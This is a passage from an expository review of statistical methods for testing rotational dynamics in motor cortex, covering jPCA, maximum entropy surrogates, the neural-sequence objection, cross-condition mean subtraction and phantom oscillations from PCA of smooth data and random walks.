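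Corrected Fisher randomization, one of the two methods that Elsayed and Cunningham developed, also starts with a shuffle. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea of testing a hypothesis by randomly reassigning the labels in an experiment. The correction then multiplies the shuffled data by a matrix of weights, so that the surrogate responses are mixtures of shuffled ones. An optimisation adjusts the weights so that the covariances between time points, between neurons and between conditions are as close as possible to those of the recording. The permutation test matched only the covariances between neurons.

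The match is only approximate, and Li notes that the surrogates may carry extra information from the recording into the null because they are reworked data. That would make it harder to say exactly which properties the null keeps.

### Tensor maximum entropy

Elsayed and Cunningham's other method, tensor maximum entropy, defines a probability distribution over whole tensors of firing rates and draws surrogates from it instead of shuffling the data. A tensor here is a three-way table of times, neurons and conditions.

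The method keeps the table's means over times, neurons and conditions, along with three covariance matrices. If $X(t,n,c)$ is the table with the means subtracted, the matrices are, apart from constant factors,

$$\Sigma_T(t,t') = \sum_{n,c} X(t,n,c)\,X(t',n,c)$$

$$\Sigma_N(n,n') = \sum_{t,c} X(t,n,c)\,X(t,n',c)$$

$$\Sigma_C(c,c') = \sum_{t,n} X(t,n,c)\,X(t,n,c')$$

$\Sigma_T$ captures smoothness, because neighbouring moments have similar rates and therefore a large covariance. $\Sigma_N$ shows which neurons rise and fall together. $\Sigma_C$ measures the similarity between the population's responses to two conditions, which depends on the neurons' tuning.

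These matrices are a very compressed description of the data. For a recording with 118 neurons, 27 conditions and 20 time points, they contain 7,021 + 378 + 210 = 7,609 distinct numbers. Listing the covariance between every pair of entries in the same table would take about two billion numbers.

Many distributions have the required means and covariances. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random distribution that still meets the constraints, so that it adds as little structure of its own as possible. For a single variable with a given mean and variance, the answer is the normal distribution. For the table, it is a normal distribution over all the entries together, which takes a simple form once the table is expressed in terms of the eigenvectors of the three matrices:

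$$p(X) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}(\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_k)\,z_{ijk}^2\Big)$$

Here $z_{ijk}$ is the strength of one particular pattern in the table, the product of eigenvector $i$ of $\Sigma_T$, eigenvector $j$ of $\Sigma_N$ and eigenvector $k$ of $\Sigma_C$. Each strength varies independently of the others, with variance $1/(\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_k)$. The only unknowns are the numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, of which there are 20 + 118 + 27 = 165 in the example. They must satisfy

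$$\sum_{j,k}\frac{1}{\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_k} = \lambda_i$$

for every eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $\Sigma_T$, together with the corresponding equations for $\Sigma_N$ and $\Sigma_C$.

To make a surrogate, the researcher draws the strengths at random, adds up the patterns and puts the means back. The covariances match those of the original data exactly on average over many surrogates, but any single surrogate deviates somewhat. The method has also been used outside motor cortex. Bondanelli, Deneux and colleagues (2021), in *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, used three types of these surrogates to study 2,343 neurons in mice listening to sounds. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023) used them to estimate a lower bound for how well activity from different animals lines up.

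### What the surrogates leave out

The surrogates keep the covariances across times, neurons and conditions but, as *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) explains, not the interactions between these that rotation requires. For example, if one neuron's rate follows a cosine and another's follows a sine of the same frequency, the sine neuron lags by a quarter of a cycle. The cosine neuron's rate then has a correlation of +1 with the sine neuron's rate a quarter of a cycle later, while the sine neuron's rate has a correlation of −1 with the cosine neuron's rate a quarter of a cycle later. This asymmetry determines the direction of rotation.

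None of the three matrices captures the asymmetry. $\Sigma_N$ compares different neurons only at the same moment, and $\Sigma_T$ compares different moments only within the same neuron. Under the maximum entropy distribution, the two lagged correlations are equal, and in this example both are zero. Each surrogate neuron still oscillates at the right frequency, but its phase relative to the other neuron is random, so a surrogate path is as likely to run clockwise as anticlockwise.

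A single surrogate can still rotate by chance. With one condition, the two neurons usually trace an ellipse, which a linear system can fit perfectly in either direction. With many conditions whose phases are unrelated, some paths run clockwise and others counterclockwise, so no single linear system fits them all. But if the conditions are strongly correlated, as they are for similar reaches, a chance rotation in one tends to appear in others. This helps explain why matched surrogates can fit linear dynamics fairly well, and why a recording with few conditions is a weak test.

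### Results in motor cortex

Elsayed and Cunningham applied the test to the rotation in motor cortex. According to Li, the recording had features that surrogates with all three kinds of correlation did not reproduce. The smoothness, tuning and correlations between neurons that the three covariance matrices capture therefore do not account for all of the structure in the recording. The 2012 shuffles could not have established this.

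However, the surrogates also rotated to some degree, probably because correlations between conditions leave fewer independent paths for the matrix to fit. If all 27 conditions were mixtures of three basic responses, a matrix that fitted those three would fit all 27. A researcher who compared the data with ordinary shuffles would attribute this part of the fit to the dynamics, although much simpler properties also produce it.

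Li points to this remaining rotation and notes that the generator model resembled the surrogates as closely as it resembled the recording. He attributes much of the rotation to correlations between neurons and between conditions, but argues that it is still just as much a sign of dynamics. In an oscillating circuit, one group of neurons excites another while suppressing itself, which partly determines which neurons are correlated. Surrogates that keep the correlations therefore also keep part of the circuit's effect. Li's argument is correct for the artificial oscillator, where the dynamics are known to be the cause. In a recording, the same correlations could also come from shared input, and the test cannot distinguish the two causes.

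### Which properties to keep

Researchers have to make a scientific judgement about which properties count as simpler, and that judgement can change the result of a test. For example, the permutation test that Michaels and colleagues designed keeps the time course of every response, so lags between neurons are part of the null. Tensor maximum entropy discards consistent lags, so they count as part of the population structure being tested. A population of tuned neurons with different lags could therefore pass the maximum entropy test but fail the permutation test. Neither result would be a mistake, because the two tests have different null hypotheses. Researchers face the same choice when they make surrogates for a language model's activations.

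We have to decide which features of the data the null should preserve, because it can't simply preserve as many as possible. A null that preserved every covariance between every pair of entries in the table would also preserve the lags, and therefore the rotation itself. Almost any recording would then fail the test, including one from a true oscillator. But a null that preserves only the average firing rates is so easy to beat that passing the test means very little.

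A structure that fails the test may still be real, but the test hasn't shown it to be stronger than one would expect from the properties preserved in the null. A failure can also reflect a shortage of data. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports that rotations were no longer significant when the researchers cut the number of neurons to match their small number of muscle signals.

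Passing the test also doesn't identify a mechanism. The recording from motor cortex has structure beyond its means and three covariance matrices, but many mechanisms could produce that structure. A circuit that generates its own rhythm would pass, but so could an area that receives a rotating input from elsewhere.

### Rotations during speech

*Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, a later study by Stavisky and colleagues, shows both kinds of limit. The researchers recorded from two men, T5 and T8, who were paralysed in the arms and legs by spinal injuries but could still speak. Each had two arrays of 96 electrodes in the part of motor cortex that normally controls the hand. The men heard one of ten short words and repeated it after a signal. The researchers analysed 250 milliseconds of activity around the start of the sound with jPCA, following the 2012 procedure,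 and compared the result with 1,000 maximum entropy surrogates that kept all three sets of covariances.

| | T5 | T8 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the first jPCA plane | 38% | 15% |
| $R^2$ of the rotation in that plane | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| $R^2$ of the rotation in six components | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Stronger than in the surrogates | Yes | No |

The test used the values for all six components. T5's result held in further sessions and with different numbers of principal components. The researchers also tested the activity after the spoken prompt, before the men repeated the word, and found no significant rotation. This comparison is useful because the electrodes and method were the same and only the timing differed.

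T8's result is hard to interpret because his data were so noisy that the test might have missed a rotation as strong as T5's. His electrodes picked up much weaker activity related to speech, and a computer could identify the word he was saying from his neural activity in 61.5% of trials, compared with 83.5% for T5. Stavisky and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to his older electrode arrays, but also mention that he tended to speak quietly and less clearly.

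The role of the rotation is uncertain even for T5. Stavisky and colleagues suggest that it could help generate the commands for the tongue, lips and jaw. They also consider that the hand area may only receive a copy of commands from elsewhere, and that its activity rotates because its local circuit tends to respond that way to any input. People can still speak after damage to this part of the cortex, so speech does not require whatever the hand area contributes.

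## The objection that the rotations are neurons firing in sequence

Suppose one neuron's firing rate peaks early in a movement, another's in the middle and a third's near the end, in the same order for every reach. The population state then moves from the first neuron's axis towards the second's and then the third's, following a curve in the same direction each time. Lebedev and colleagues argued in 2019 that the rotations in motor cortex are little more than the result of this kind of sequential firing. They thought the rotations reveal almost nothing about how the cortex controls movement, because neurons can fire in sequence for many reasons.

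### The order of peaks in the recordings

They reanalysed a 2012 data set that Churchland's laboratory had put online, which contains the averaged firing rates of 218 units in monkey N for each of 108 conditions. They averaged each neuron's rate over all conditions, found the time of its peak, and sorted the neurons from earliest to latest. In a colour chart with one row per neuron, the sorted activity formed a diagonal band.

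The band by itself means little, since even random responses form one when sorted by their own peaks. Plotting single conditions in the same order was more informative, and the band remained, with some jitter. Neurons with similar peak times also had strongly correlated activity, while those with very different peak times had weak or negative correlations.

Lebedev and colleagues then split the sorted list into 73 early, 73 intermediate and 72 late neurons and used the average rate of each group as an axis. Each condition traced a curved path that resembled the circles from jPCA. Shuffling the conditions separately for each neuron hardly changed these paths, and the paths in the first three principal components also stayed curved. Neurons that keep the same order in time are therefore enough to produce this kind of curvature, even if they respond most to different reaches.

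But when they ran jPCA on the shuffled data, it returned noise. They then delayed the activity in conditions 55 to 108 by 100 milliseconds and filled the gap with each response's first value. The delay left the order of the neurons unchanged, but jPCA now returned circles.

### What the subtraction leaves behind

The explanation lies in the cross-condition mean, which jPCA subtracts by default. Suppose that every neuron produces the same bump of activity $g$, that neuron $n$ produces it with a delay $\tau_n$, and that the bump has height $a_{nc}$ in condition $c$. Subtracting the neuron's mean over conditions leaves

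$$x_n(t,c) = (a_{nc}-\bar a_n)\,g(t-\tau_n)$$

The neuron keeps its place in the sequence, but its bump now has a weight that is positive in some conditions and negative in others. The skew-symmetric fit depends on the products of one neuron's rate of change with another neuron's activity, summed over times and conditions:

$$\sum_{t,c}\dot x_n x_m = \Big[\sum_c (a_{nc}-\bar a_n)(a_{mc}-\bar a_m)\Big]\Big[\sum_t \dot g(t-\tau_n)\,g(t-\tau_m)\Big]$$

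The right-hand factor captures the order in which the two neurons peak. Apart from effects at the ends of the time window, it changes sign when the neurons swap roles, and it is zero when they peak together. A matrix with this property is skew-symmetric, as a rotation requires. The left-hand factor measures whether the two neurons' heights vary together across conditions. After the shuffle, the heights of different neurons are unrelated, so this factor is close to zero for every pair and the sequence contributes almost nothing to the sum. jPCA then fits the chance correlations that remain, which are about $1/\sqrt{108} \approx 0.1$ with 108 conditions.

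The delay changes this. Let $\mathbf{s}(t)$ be the list of all neurons' mean rates before the delay. Half of the conditions now follow $\mathbf{s}(t)$ and the other half follow $\mathbf{s}(t-\Delta)$, each with random weights added. Subtracting the average of the two leaves

$$\pm\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathbf{s}(t)-\mathbf{s}(t-\Delta)\big] \approx \pm\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\,\dot{\mathbf{s}}(t)$$

where the approximation holds for short delays. This is a copy of the sequence's rate of change. It is itself a sequence, because each neuron's rate rises and then falls in turn. All neurons now share a sign in any one condition, so the left-hand factor is no longer close to zero and the rotation returns. The two groups of conditions start on opposite sides of the circle and travel in the same direction.

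In a simpler case, half of the neurons follow a sine and the other half a cosine, identically in every condition. The population state moves in a circle, but subtracting the mean across conditions leaves zero. If the period is 600 milliseconds and half of the conditions start 100 milliseconds late, the subtraction leaves a circle with half the original radius, since $\sin(\pi \times 100/600) = 0.5$.

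The derivation also limits the objection. The circles that appear after the delay come from one path and its mirror image, so the 108 conditions don't provide 108 views of the process. Churchland and colleagues subtracted the mean to avoid this problem. The original recording gave circles without an added delay, so a sequence with fixed timing and unrelated heights cannot explain the 2012 result. Either the neurons' heights vary together across reaches, the timing differs between reaches, or the activity contains something other than a sequence.

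### Simulations with and without a sequence

Lebedev and colleagues also ran a simulation of 218 neurons and 108 conditions that bore almost no resemblance to motor cortex. Each neuron produced a bell-shaped bump of activity of random height and had no preferred direction. In the version with a sequence, each neuron peaked 1 millisecond after the one before it.

| Data | jPCA with the mean subtracted | jPCA without subtraction |
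|---|---|---|
| Recording | Circles | Circles |
| Recording with conditions shuffled | Noise | Circles |
| Shuffled recording, half of the conditions delayed | Circles | – |
| Simulated sequence, one starting time | Noise | Circles |
| Simulated sequence, two or three starting times | Circles | – |
| Simulated neurons that all peak together | No circles | No circles |

With two starting times, the first neuron peaked at 50 milliseconds in half of the conditions and at 200 milliseconds in the rest. When all the neurons peaked together, no circles appeared, even with three starting times. This agrees with the formula, whose right-hand factor is zero when all the delays $\tau_n$ are equal.

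These simulations show that jPCA can find rotation in a population that has none of the special properties of motor cortex. With default settings, though, it did so only when the starting time of the simulated sequence varied.

### The dispute over mean subtraction

Lebedev and colleagues consider it arbitrary to subtract the average response across conditions. They argue that the equation jPCA fits is meant to describe firing rates, not differences from an average. If the average response influences the population, they argue, it should be included in the equation, and the model should account for the brain structure that generates it. They compare the procedure to studying a mass on a spring by subtracting the average motion over different masses and springs. They add that the average depends on the event used to align the trials, and that continuous tasks, such as following a moving target,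 have no discrete conditions to average over.

For linear dynamics there is a good answer to the objection about the equation. Suppose that the population follows $\dot{\mathbf{x}} = M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{u}(t)$ with the same $M$ and the same input $\mathbf{u}(t)$ in every condition. The cross-condition mean then follows the same equation, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}) = M(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})$$

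The shared input cancels and $M$ does not change. This fails if $M$ differs between conditions, as it would for different masses and springs, but the dynamical view holds that $M$ is the same for all reaches. It also fails if the dynamics are strongly nonlinear.

The discarded part of the activity is large. In *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing*, Kaufman, Seely and colleagues (2016) used six data sets from monkeys J and N to separate activity that was nearly identical for all reaches from activity that differed between them. The shared activity made up 49 to 77% of the variance their method captured, with the highest figure coming from a data set with 108 conditions. Its largest component changed abruptly about 150 milliseconds before the hand moved, and the timing of that change predicted most of the trial-to-trial variation in reaction time.

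If the first jPCA plane holds 28% of the remaining variance, the average in the 2012 study, it holds only about 6 to 14% of the total. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different time windows. The rotation may still be important for controlling the reach, but in most of these data sets it is a pattern in the smaller part of the activity.

Researchers still differ on whether to subtract the mean. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, a 2026 study of typing, subtracted it before running jPCA. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical*, also from 2026, kept it so that the oscillations could be compared directly with those in artificial networks.

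### Turning the data into a figure of eight

In another demonstration, Lebedev and colleagues chose the shape in advance. They used linear regression to find two weighted sums of the neurons' rates that would trace a circle, and then two that would trace a figure of eight:

$$x = \cos\frac{2\pi t}{T}, \qquad y = \sin\frac{4\pi t}{T}$$

where $T$ is the length of the trial. Both fits worked. Weights fitted to half of the conditions also produced the right shapes in the other half. Nobody would conclude that motor cortex computes with figures of eight, so they asked why anyone should draw a comparable conclusion from circles.

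The regression's fit came entirely from the cross-condition mean, which jPCA subtracts by default. The target curve was the same for every reach, so differences between reaches could not help the fit. Subtracting the mean first would have left rates that summed to zero over conditions at every moment, and the best weights would all have been zero.

This also explains the success on held-out conditions, since they contain the same large shared signal. A linear readout with 218 adjustable weights can trace many different curves if the population passes through enough distinct states in a consistent order. A good fit, even on new conditions, doesn't show that the chosen curve is part of the brain's mechanism. The same caution applies to any readout trained on a population with a strong common time course.

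The demonstration is less informative about jPCA itself, which has no target curve. Its skew-symmetric matrix has only 15 free parameters, which must predict the change in state at every moment and in every condition. jPCA can fail, and did on the shuffled recording, which the regression could still fit to both shapes.

### Tuned neurons with time lags

The heights in the derivation need not be random. Neurons that prefer the same direction respond strongly to the same reaches, so their heights vary together and the left-hand factor is not zero. A sequence of tuned neurons can therefore produce rotations even after the subtraction, without added delays.

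Michaels and colleagues simulated velocity-tuned neurons firing in sequence during reaches in 13 directions. The neurons' time lags had a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, close to the 70 milliseconds in an earlier recording. The rotation grew rapidly once the lags varied by more than the width of each neuron's burst of activity, which had a standard deviation of 56 milliseconds. The ratio of the skew-symmetric fit to the unconstrained fit was 0.79 for the simulation and 0.77 for the monkey's recording, so jPCA alone could not distinguish them.

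The objection that jPCA can miss rotations in permuted data is fair for a plain shuffle, such as the one Lebedev and colleagues ran. But when the covariance-matched permutation test restored the covariances, the rotations of the tuned neurons came back, so jPCA could still find them in at least this kind of surrogate.

The comparison in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* provides further evidence, though it is less decisive on lags. In a recording from monkey J, 25 patterns shared by all neurons reconstructed the data 68% worse than 25 patterns shared by all conditions. Three dynamical models had the same preference as the recordings, and two tuning models had the opposite one. The tuning models had no time lags, however, and lags can change the result. If all reaches are straight and have the same speed profile, the response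 of a neuron with preferred direction $\theta_n$ to a reach in direction $\theta_c$ varies with

$$\cos(\theta_c-\theta_n) = \cos\theta_c\cos\theta_n + \sin\theta_c\sin\theta_n$$

Once the mean is subtracted, two patterns are enough to describe every condition, whatever the neurons' lags. Describing the neurons takes more patterns, because each lag produces a different time course. Tuned neurons with lags can therefore show the same preference as a dynamical system. The monkeys also made curved reaches, whose speed profiles differ, so this simplification does not hold for them.

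The tensor analysis is better evidence against the simplest kind of sequence, in which reaches differ only by small delays. In that case, a single pattern would describe all conditions after the mean was subtracted. Seely and colleagues needed 25 patterns to bring the error below 5% at a single moment in monkey J's data. Some of these patterns probably describe noise, but the rates were averaged and smoothed, so noise is unlikely to account for all of them.

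### Consistent and inconsistent neurons

Vyas and colleagues raised a more direct objection to the sequence account in their 2020 review. Many neurons in motor cortex peak several times during one reach, or peak at different times in different conditions. Neither would happen if each neuron peaked once, in a fixed order. They also noted that activity in the supplementary motor area, which sends signals to motor cortex, is complex but does not rotate during reaching, and neither does muscle activity.

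Lebedev replied in *Rotational dynamics versus sequence-like responses* with new results from the recordings. Many neurons kept the shape and timing of their response across reaches. Others were as variable as the review described, but they also became active in sequence, as shown by the times at which their responses differed most between conditions. Both kinds of response contributed to the rotations. Lebedev saw no contradiction in principle between sequences and the dynamical view, a considerable retreat from the 2019 paper's claim that the method gave little or no insight.

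Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, extended the argument to 59 recordings from several brain areas. Their "travelling wave" is activity that passes along the list of neurons sorted by peak time, and it need not cross the surface of the cortex. To measure rotation, they arranged the products of activity and rate of change from the derivation above in a matrix. Their gyration number consists of the real and imaginary parts of the matrix's largest pair of eigenvalues, divided by the sum of the magnitudes of all the eigenvalues. A large imaginary part indicates rotation, and a large real part indicates growth or decay.

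They concluded that a wave is enough to produce rotation within one condition, but not consistent rotation across conditions. Consistent rotation also required the conditions to differ enough in overall amplitude, compared with the variation between neurons within a condition. This fits the derivation, because if all neurons grow and shrink together from one reach to the next, the subtraction leaves larger and smaller copies of the same sequence, some of them inverted, and these all rotate in the same direction. The rotation vanishes if each neuron's amplitude varies independently.

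The wave was present in all 59 recordings, including those without consistent rotation, so finding one in a sorted chart cannot explain why activity rotates in some areas and not others. The wave model's good fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Kuzmina and colleagues fitted a bump separately to each neuron in each condition. This tests whether a response resembles a single bump, but not whether the neurons keep their order. They say that the model describes the data and is not a theory of how motor cortex generates movement.

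Neurons can fire in sequence without producing a rotation. *Mesoscale functional architecture in medial posterior parietal cortex* (2026) examined neurons that carried information about an animal's previous choice. In area A, these neurons peaked one after another and jPCA found a rotation, as the researchers had expected from the sequence. Activity in a neighbouring area, AM, was also sequential, but it was less specific to the choice and did not rotate. A sequence that is similar for both choices would largely disappear if the analysis subtracted the mean across choices.

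### Whether a sequence is a rival explanation

A rotating population normally contains a sequence. Suppose that the state moves around a circle at speed $\omega$ and starts at angle $\theta_c$ in condition $c$. A neuron whose preferred angle on the circle is $\phi_n$ then has the rate

$$r_n(t,c) = \cos(\omega t + \theta_c - \phi_n)$$

and peaks when $t = (\phi_n-\theta_c)/\omega$. Neurons with different preferred angles peak one after another. Pointing out that the neurons fire in sequence therefore does not refute the dynamical view, which predicts the same thing.

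Michaels and colleagues trained an artificial network to produce reaches. The network was a dynamical system, and its activity rotated in a way that passed their permutation test. When they described its 200 units as neurons tuned to velocity, the description explained 63% of the variance in an average unit and assigned the units a wide range of time lags, even though nothing in the network's design gave any unit a fixed lag.

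The formula distinguishes a rotation with different starting states from a sequence with fixed timing. At 2 cycles per second, a quarter-turn difference between two starting states moves every neuron's peak by 125 milliseconds, although peaks can drop out of one end of the window and reappear at the other. In a fixed sequence, only the heights of the peaks change between reaches. A delay in the whole movement would also shift all the peaks, so the data must be aligned to the start of the movement before reaches are compared. In a rotation, the preparatory state should then predict the shift. The variable peak times that Vyas and colleagues describe count against a completely fixed sequence, but they don't by themselves show that the starting state sets the timing.

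Even a perfect match would not show what causes the sequence. One neuron might excite the next, which would make the sequence itself a dynamical system. The neurons might instead receive a common input with different delays, or belong to successive stages of processing. Lebedev and colleagues point out that jPCA would find rotations in neurons pooled from different monkeys, which do not form a circuit. They suggest looking at how neurons vary together from trial to trial. This requires simultaneous recordings, because averaging over trials discards that variation.

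A useful test is whether the state on a single trial predicts something that the average sequence cannot. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, identified a rotation in the brain activity of resting mice and then gave the mice a cue at random times. The phase of the rotation when the cue arrived predicted whether the mouse would pull a lever. An average response aligned to the cue could not have predicted this, because the phase differed from trial to trial. The result is still a correlation, and something else, such as a change in alertness, could affect both the phase and the response.

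Disturbing the activity partway through a movement would distinguish the explanations more clearly. If the population generates its own sequence, pushing the state forward along its path should make the rest of the sequence run early. If an outside signal sets the timing, the neurons should return to their original schedule after the disturbance.

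## How principal component analysis makes smooth data look oscillatory

jPCA looks for rotations only among the top six principal components, so a bias in PCA can carry over into the rotations. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA does have such a bias. Smooth data can have wave-shaped components even when nothing in the data oscillates. The result also matters for artificial networks, because researchers use PCA to plot how a network's parameters change during training and how its activations change from layer to layer.

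### Phantom oscillations

Projecting the population state onto a principal component at each moment gives that component a time course. A phantom oscillation is a time course that looks like a sine wave even though no neuron's firing rate does. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on the paper, attributes phantom oscillations to signals that are smooth in time or space and to signals that are shifted copies of one another. Most neural recordings have both properties, because firing rates change gradually and neurons respond at slightly different times.

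Shinn's published code, *figures from pca paper*, simulates 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones, and a branching manifold, whose points lie along paths that split. It also draws brain maps from MRI, which are smooth across space.

Konstantin (2012), a blogger, had earlier demonstrated the effect of shifts with a list of 250 numbers: 50 random values, each repeated five times. PCA of 1,000 copies of this list, each shifted by a random amount, returned sine and cosine waves. After random shifts, the covariance between two positions in the list depends only on the distance between them. Multiplying a list by such a matrix blends each point with its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. This can change the height of a sine wave but not its shape, so sine waves are the matrix's eigenvectors.

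*Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) explains that smooth paths have nearly the same property, because the similarity between two moments depends mostly on the time between them. The blog post also mentions a 1994 book on human genetics that found periodic patterns with PCA. In 2008, two geneticists explained those patterns as a product of the method. Researchers have known for decades that PCA of natural images produces waves.

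### A random walk in many dimensions

A random walk is the simplest case in which to derive the waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked it out for a walk of $n$ steps:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \boldsymbol{\xi}_t$$

Each step $\boldsymbol{\xi}_t$ has a random direction, and we can set its length to 1. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to each other. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.01. The positions at times $s$ and $t$ share their first $\min(s,t)$ steps, so their dot product is close to $\min(s,t)$.

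The time course $u(t)$ of a principal component is an eigenvector of the matrix of these dot products, after subtracting the walk's mean position:

$$\sum_s \min(t,s)\,u(s) - c = \lambda\, u(t)$$

where the constant $c$ comes from subtracting the mean. As $t$ increases, $\min(t,s)$ rises by 1 per step until $t=s$ and then stays level. Its second difference is therefore −1 at $t=s$ and zero everywhere else. Taking the second difference of both sides removes $c$ and leaves

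$$\lambda\,\big[u(t+1)-2u(t)+u(t-1)\big] = -u(t)$$

A function whose curvature is proportional to minus its own value is a sine or cosine wave. The equation also makes $u$ flat at both ends of the walk, so the solutions are cosines that complete a whole number of half-cycles. Apart from a shift of half a step,

$$u_k(t) \propto \cos\frac{\pi k t}{n}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\,[1-\cos(\pi k/n)]} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

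Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \ldots = \pi^2/6$, component $k$ accounts for a fraction $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first three components account for about 61%, 15% and 7%, and the first six together account for 91%. A random walk in thousands of dimensions therefore looks low-dimensional.

The height of each wave is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, and so to $1/k$. If the first component is $\cos\theta$, with $\theta=\pi t/n$, the second is

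$$\tfrac12\cos 2\theta = \cos^2\theta - \tfrac12$$

Plotting the second against the first gives the parabola $y=x^2-\tfrac12$:

| Part of the walk completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Second component | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The path runs steadily from right to left while it dips and comes back up. Plotting the third component against the first gives an S-shaped curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the formulas on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match. The walk needs many dimensions to produce these curves. In the plots from *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post about the same effect, a walk in five dimensions still looked random, while one in 500 dimensions was a clean curve.

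Held-out data do not expose the artifact, as Shinn also showed. New data with the same smoothness produce the same waves.

### How far this explains the rotations in motor cortex

The 2012 finding needs two patterns a quarter of a cycle apart and the same direction of rotation in every condition. Smoothness alone can supply the first. The components of a random walk all have different frequencies, but jPCA is free to mix them. The second component is a cosine with one full cycle, and a weighted sum of the first, third and fifth reproduces the matching sine almost exactly:

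$$\sin 2\theta \approx 0.85\cos\theta - 0.51\cos 3\theta - 0.12\cos 5\theta$$

The top six components of a random walk therefore contain a plane in which the path is nearly a circle. That plane accounts for about a third of the variance, slightly more than the average of 28% in the first jPCA plane of the monkey recordings. jPCA may not find exactly this plane, but a circular path in a single condition is still weak evidence of rotational dynamics.

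If the conditions follow unrelated smooth paths, some paths turn one way and some the other, so no single matrix fits them all. Real recordings rotated more strongly than the flipped data from 2012 and the maximum entropy surrogates, both of which preserve the smoothness of the recordings, so smoothness alone cannot explain the whole result. It can explain part of the result when the conditions resemble each other, because their paths then tend to turn the same way.

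Shifts between neurons are harder to dismiss because they produce both properties. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) derives their effect for neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$. If neuron $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$, its response is

$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,\dot z(t)$$

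Time shifts add a second component to data that would otherwise have only one. The second component's time course is the signal's rate of change. For a bell-shaped signal with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, shifts with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds give the second component about $20^2/(2\times50^2) = 8\%$ of the first one's variance. In recordings from a working memory task, the second and third components related to the animal's decision resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and the researchers judged them likely artifacts.

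Plotting a bell-shaped signal against its rate of change gives a loop that turns in the same direction whether the response is large or small. Michaels and colleagues designed the relevant control, a permutation test that keeps every neuron's lag, and the monkey recording passed it.

Lebedev and colleagues simulated sequences in which the population state follows a curved path, so their results cast more doubt on what the rotations mean than on whether they exist. But Dyer and Kording cite this work when remarking that jPCA can find rotations that don't exist.

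### Checks and alternatives to PCA

Dyer and Kording illustrate the general problem with three sets of points that have identical principal components: a single cloud, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur. They suggest methods whose assumptions better match how the data arose. Convolutional models help with shifts because they can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. Independent component analysis does not require components to be perpendicular, and non-negative matrix factorisation prevents positive and negative parts from cancelling. But they warn that more flexible methods can also find structure that isn't there, so a control is still needed after changing methods.

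The control data also have to be smooth. A reader of *The purposeful drunkard* proposed resampling the data to break their correlations and comparing the component sizes before and after. A random walk would easily pass this test, since its first component accounts for 61% of the variance and shuffling each coordinate separately would spread the variance over many components.

*Monte Carlo SSA*, by Allen and Smith, is an older and better model from climate research. It tests for oscillations against coloured noise, which is random but correlated between neighbouring values. *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics* (2026) uses another smooth null to test whether activity in the frontal cortex of mice reveals how far a trial has progressed. The researchers made 500 surrogates per mouse by shifting each trial's activity in time by a random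 amount, the same for all neurons. This keeps the smoothness and the correlations between neurons and breaks only the match between activity and progress.

The shape of the components can sometimes help distinguish real structure from phantom oscillations without surrogates. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains that in phantom oscillations, each component usually has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper's networks were trained on modular arithmetic and nuclear physics, and the leading components of their internal vectors for proton numbers separated even from odd. Smoothness cannot produce this pattern, because an even-odd pattern reverses at every step and is the least smooth pattern possible.

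### Paths of parameters during training

Training also moves a network's parameters along a path in a high-dimensional space. A 2016 paper plotted such paths with PCA and found oscillations that its author could not easily explain. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wrote their derivation to explain such plots and used the random walk as the control.

They trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps. They recorded the parameters at every step for 1,500 steps at the start, middle and end of training, and projected them onto 30,000 random dimensions to make PCA feasible. They then compared the components' variances with the formula. In the middle of training, the plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was a larger first component, especially at the end, which indicates a steady drift in one direction. In the same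 comparison, a linear classifier's components were closer to those of a random walk with a pull towards a fixed point. The pull flattens the variances of the leading components.

We can therefore learn very little about training from the curves in such plots, but the extra variance in the first component is informative. ResNet-50-v2 reached 71% accuracy on images it had not seen, so its updates were not random. *The purposeful drunkard* goes too far in treating random-walk behaviour as a sign that a network is not learning. The derivation requires steps of similar length in nearly perpendicular directions, and useful updates can have both properties.

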